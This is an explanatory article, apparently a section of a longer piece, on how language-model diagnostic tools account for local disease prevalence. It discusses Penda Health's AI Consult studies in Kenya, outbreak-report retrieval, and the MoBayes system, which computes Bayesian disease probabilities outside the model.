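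The examples could even make a base-rate shortcut worse. In every one, the patient lives where the disease occurs and has it, so a model could learn that a place name reliably indicates a tropical disease. Examples from the four-version set above would teach it that travellers from the same place can have different illnesses, because one traveller from Nigeria has malaria and another has a cold. To check that the model had learned something general, researchers would need to test it on diseases and countries absent from the examples.

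### What Kenyan clinics told their model

The best evidence from actual clinics concerns AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a private network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. Clinicians using this first version of the tool pressed a button to send the patient's notes to the model with a standing prompt. The model had no further training on Kenyan patient data, no Kenyan guidelines and no connection to a source of local information.

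The doctors judged that the model's diagnostic reasoning fully fitted the patient's clinical and social context, including local disease patterns, in 94% of consultations. It fitted partly in 5.3% and not at all in 0.5% (seven cases). Some of the poor advice involved local conditions other than disease. The model sometimes suggested tests that the clinics didn't have or medicines that weren't on local lists. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level.

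That is a good result for a model with so little local help, but we can learn little from it about base rates. The doctors gave one rating for context as a whole, and only 7% of the consultations were for a fever or general infection, where location should matter most. Of the 115 responses that the doctors considered potentially harmful, 37 omitted a critical possible diagnosis, but the study doesn't report how many of those diagnoses were infections linked to a place.

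The next version of Penda's prompts included explicit instructions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) prints these prompts in full. They place the clinic in Nairobi, and the prompt for checking diagnoses tells the model to "consider local epidemiology without over-indexing on tropical diseases". This addressed both worries about location, but the prompt gave no disease frequencies, so the model had to work out how common malaria is in Nairobi compared with the rest of Kenya.

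In a later randomised trial in the same network, clinicians prescribed malaria drugs to only 59 of 9,347 patients, although 60% of the patients had a feverish or infectious illness. A model that linked "Kenya" with malaria would have raised many false alarms. Penda's clinicians seem well aware that few of their patients have malaria. In four of the six sample consultations that Korom and colleagues print, the clinician had noted that the patient had no history of travel, and most of these notes specified travel to a malarial area.

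In a comparison covering 39,849 visits, clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Both this comparison and the randomised trial compared having the tool with not having it, so neither can show whether the sentence about tropical diseases helped. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that treatment failed in 2.2% of the trial's patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Six of 30 malaria prescriptions with the tool, and seven of 29 without it, went to patients with a negative test or no test. With so few prescriptions, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

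The instructions Korom and colleagues gave their reviewers could be useful for the four-version test. Reviewers scored the diagnosis and the choice of tests separately, so a clinician could get full marks for naming the most likely illness and still get the lowest mark for tests, for example by not ordering a malaria test for a feverish patient who had visited a malarial area. If the fever had another likely cause, such as a respiratory infection, a malaria test was optional, though worth considering after such a visit. A model scored this way could list a cold first for the man from Nigeria and still address malaria in its choice of tests.

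### Supplying current disease figures

Asking a model to consider local disease patterns works only if the model has information about them. The next step is retrieval, in which a program looks up current information and adds it to the prompt. *ARIES* (2026) describes one part of such a system, a team of AI agents that monitors outbreaks and collects reports from sources such as the World Health Organization and CDC. It is designed for public health surveillance, and using it to diagnose individual patients would take further work.

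That step is hard because surveillance reports rarely include the number needed for a diagnosis. Suppose a bulletin reports 500 cases of dengue last month in a city of two million. If 20,000 residents saw a doctor about a fever that month, the reported cases were 2.5% of those fevers. If doctors reported only one dengue case in four, the true share was 10%. The bulletin gives neither the number of fevers nor the reporting rate, and a visitor's risk may differ from a resident's.

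A model given only a bulletin about a tripling of dengue cases may rank dengue first for every fever in the city. The bulletin would then bias the diagnosis as other vivid details do. Outbreak notices are especially likely to have this effect because health agencies publish them about unusual events and have no reason to report that most fevers have common causes, such as colds.

Attaching the text of a non-US guideline greatly improved models' advice on brain and spine scans, so models can use local documents when they have them. But applying a recommendation is easier than weighing how common a disease is against a patient's symptoms. Researchers could test this harder skill by giving a model the same patient with no local data, with a bulletin, with a share of fevers calculated from the bulletin, and with last year's figures. The model's estimate should follow the calculated share and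 depend less on the old figures.

### Calculating the probabilities outside the model

Even a model with the right figures may combine them badly. In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) give the calculation to a separate program. The language model in their system, MoBayes, only talks to the patient and turns each reply into a finding, a value and a level of confidence, such as "fever, yes, likely". The program stores the starting probability of each disease and the probability of each finding in people who have that disease, and applies Bayes' rule to all the diseases at once.

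An uncertain reply counts for less than a definite one. After each reply, the program updates the probability of every disease, chooses the next question and passes it to the language model to phrase. It gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set probability, and gives none if the questions run out first. The language model never receives the probabilities, so a mention of Nigeria can't bias it towards malaria, and the trip can change the diagnosis only through the numbers in the table.

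Kesmen and colleagues designed the table so that a clinic could replace the starting probabilities and the probabilities of findings with local figures, without retraining the language model. In the example below, a patient has malaria, influenza or some other illness. A low platelet count occurs in 60% of malaria cases and 10% of the other cases.

| Starting probabilities | Malaria before the blood test | Malaria after a low platelet count |
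|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three, ignoring prevalence | 33% | 75% |
| Local figures for place A | 20% | 60% |
| Local figures for place B | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A prevalence-neutral table, which starts every disease at the same probability, would give the same answer everywhere and be badly wrong in place B. Replacing the column of starting probabilities with local figures corrects this, and a doctor can inspect the numbers. The figures still have to describe the right people. Those for Oslo residents would be wrong for one who has just come back from Ghana, so the program would need starting probabilities for each recent destination. Alternatively, it could treat the trip as a finding, as long as it didn't also count the trip in the starting probabilities.

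In tests with simulated patients, MoBayes with a small language model did better than larger models that handled the whole consultation alone. Its advantage persisted when the researchers filled its table with probabilities from the same language model it was being compared with. This suggests that models contain more information about disease probabilities than they use in a conversation. In one benchmark, however, the table came from about a million synthetic records in the same collection as the test patients, so its frequencies were almost exactly right. A real clinic would not have such accurate figures for its own patients.

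The method has other weaknesses for travellers. It treats findings as independent within each disease, so it can overstate the evidence when findings tend to occur together. It also can't diagnose a disease that is missing from its table, which listed 49 diseases in that benchmark. Someone building a table for Oslo might leave out imported infections.

The way MoBayes chooses questions could also delay the one about travel. It asks whichever question has the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis:

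**expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer**

Suppose 2% of a clinic's feverish patients have recently been to Africa, 17% of those patients have malaria, and no other patients have it. Asking about travel to Africa would reduce uncertainty about malaria by only about 0.02 bits on average, because nearly everyone would answer no. Now suppose two common illnesses are equally likely, and 80% of people with one have a cough, compared with 40% of people with the other. Asking about a cough would reduce uncertainty about which illness the patient has by about 0.12 bits, six times as much. A program that always asked the question that reduces uncertainty most would ask about the cough first and might never ask about travel.

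A clinic could fix this by making the travel question compulsory for every patient with a fever, as official guidance on malaria in effect requires. It could also add a second, much lower threshold for testing. MoBayes stops when one disease is probable enough to diagnose, but a program that tracks the probability of every disease could also recommend a malaria test whenever the probability of malaria passed, for example, 1%.
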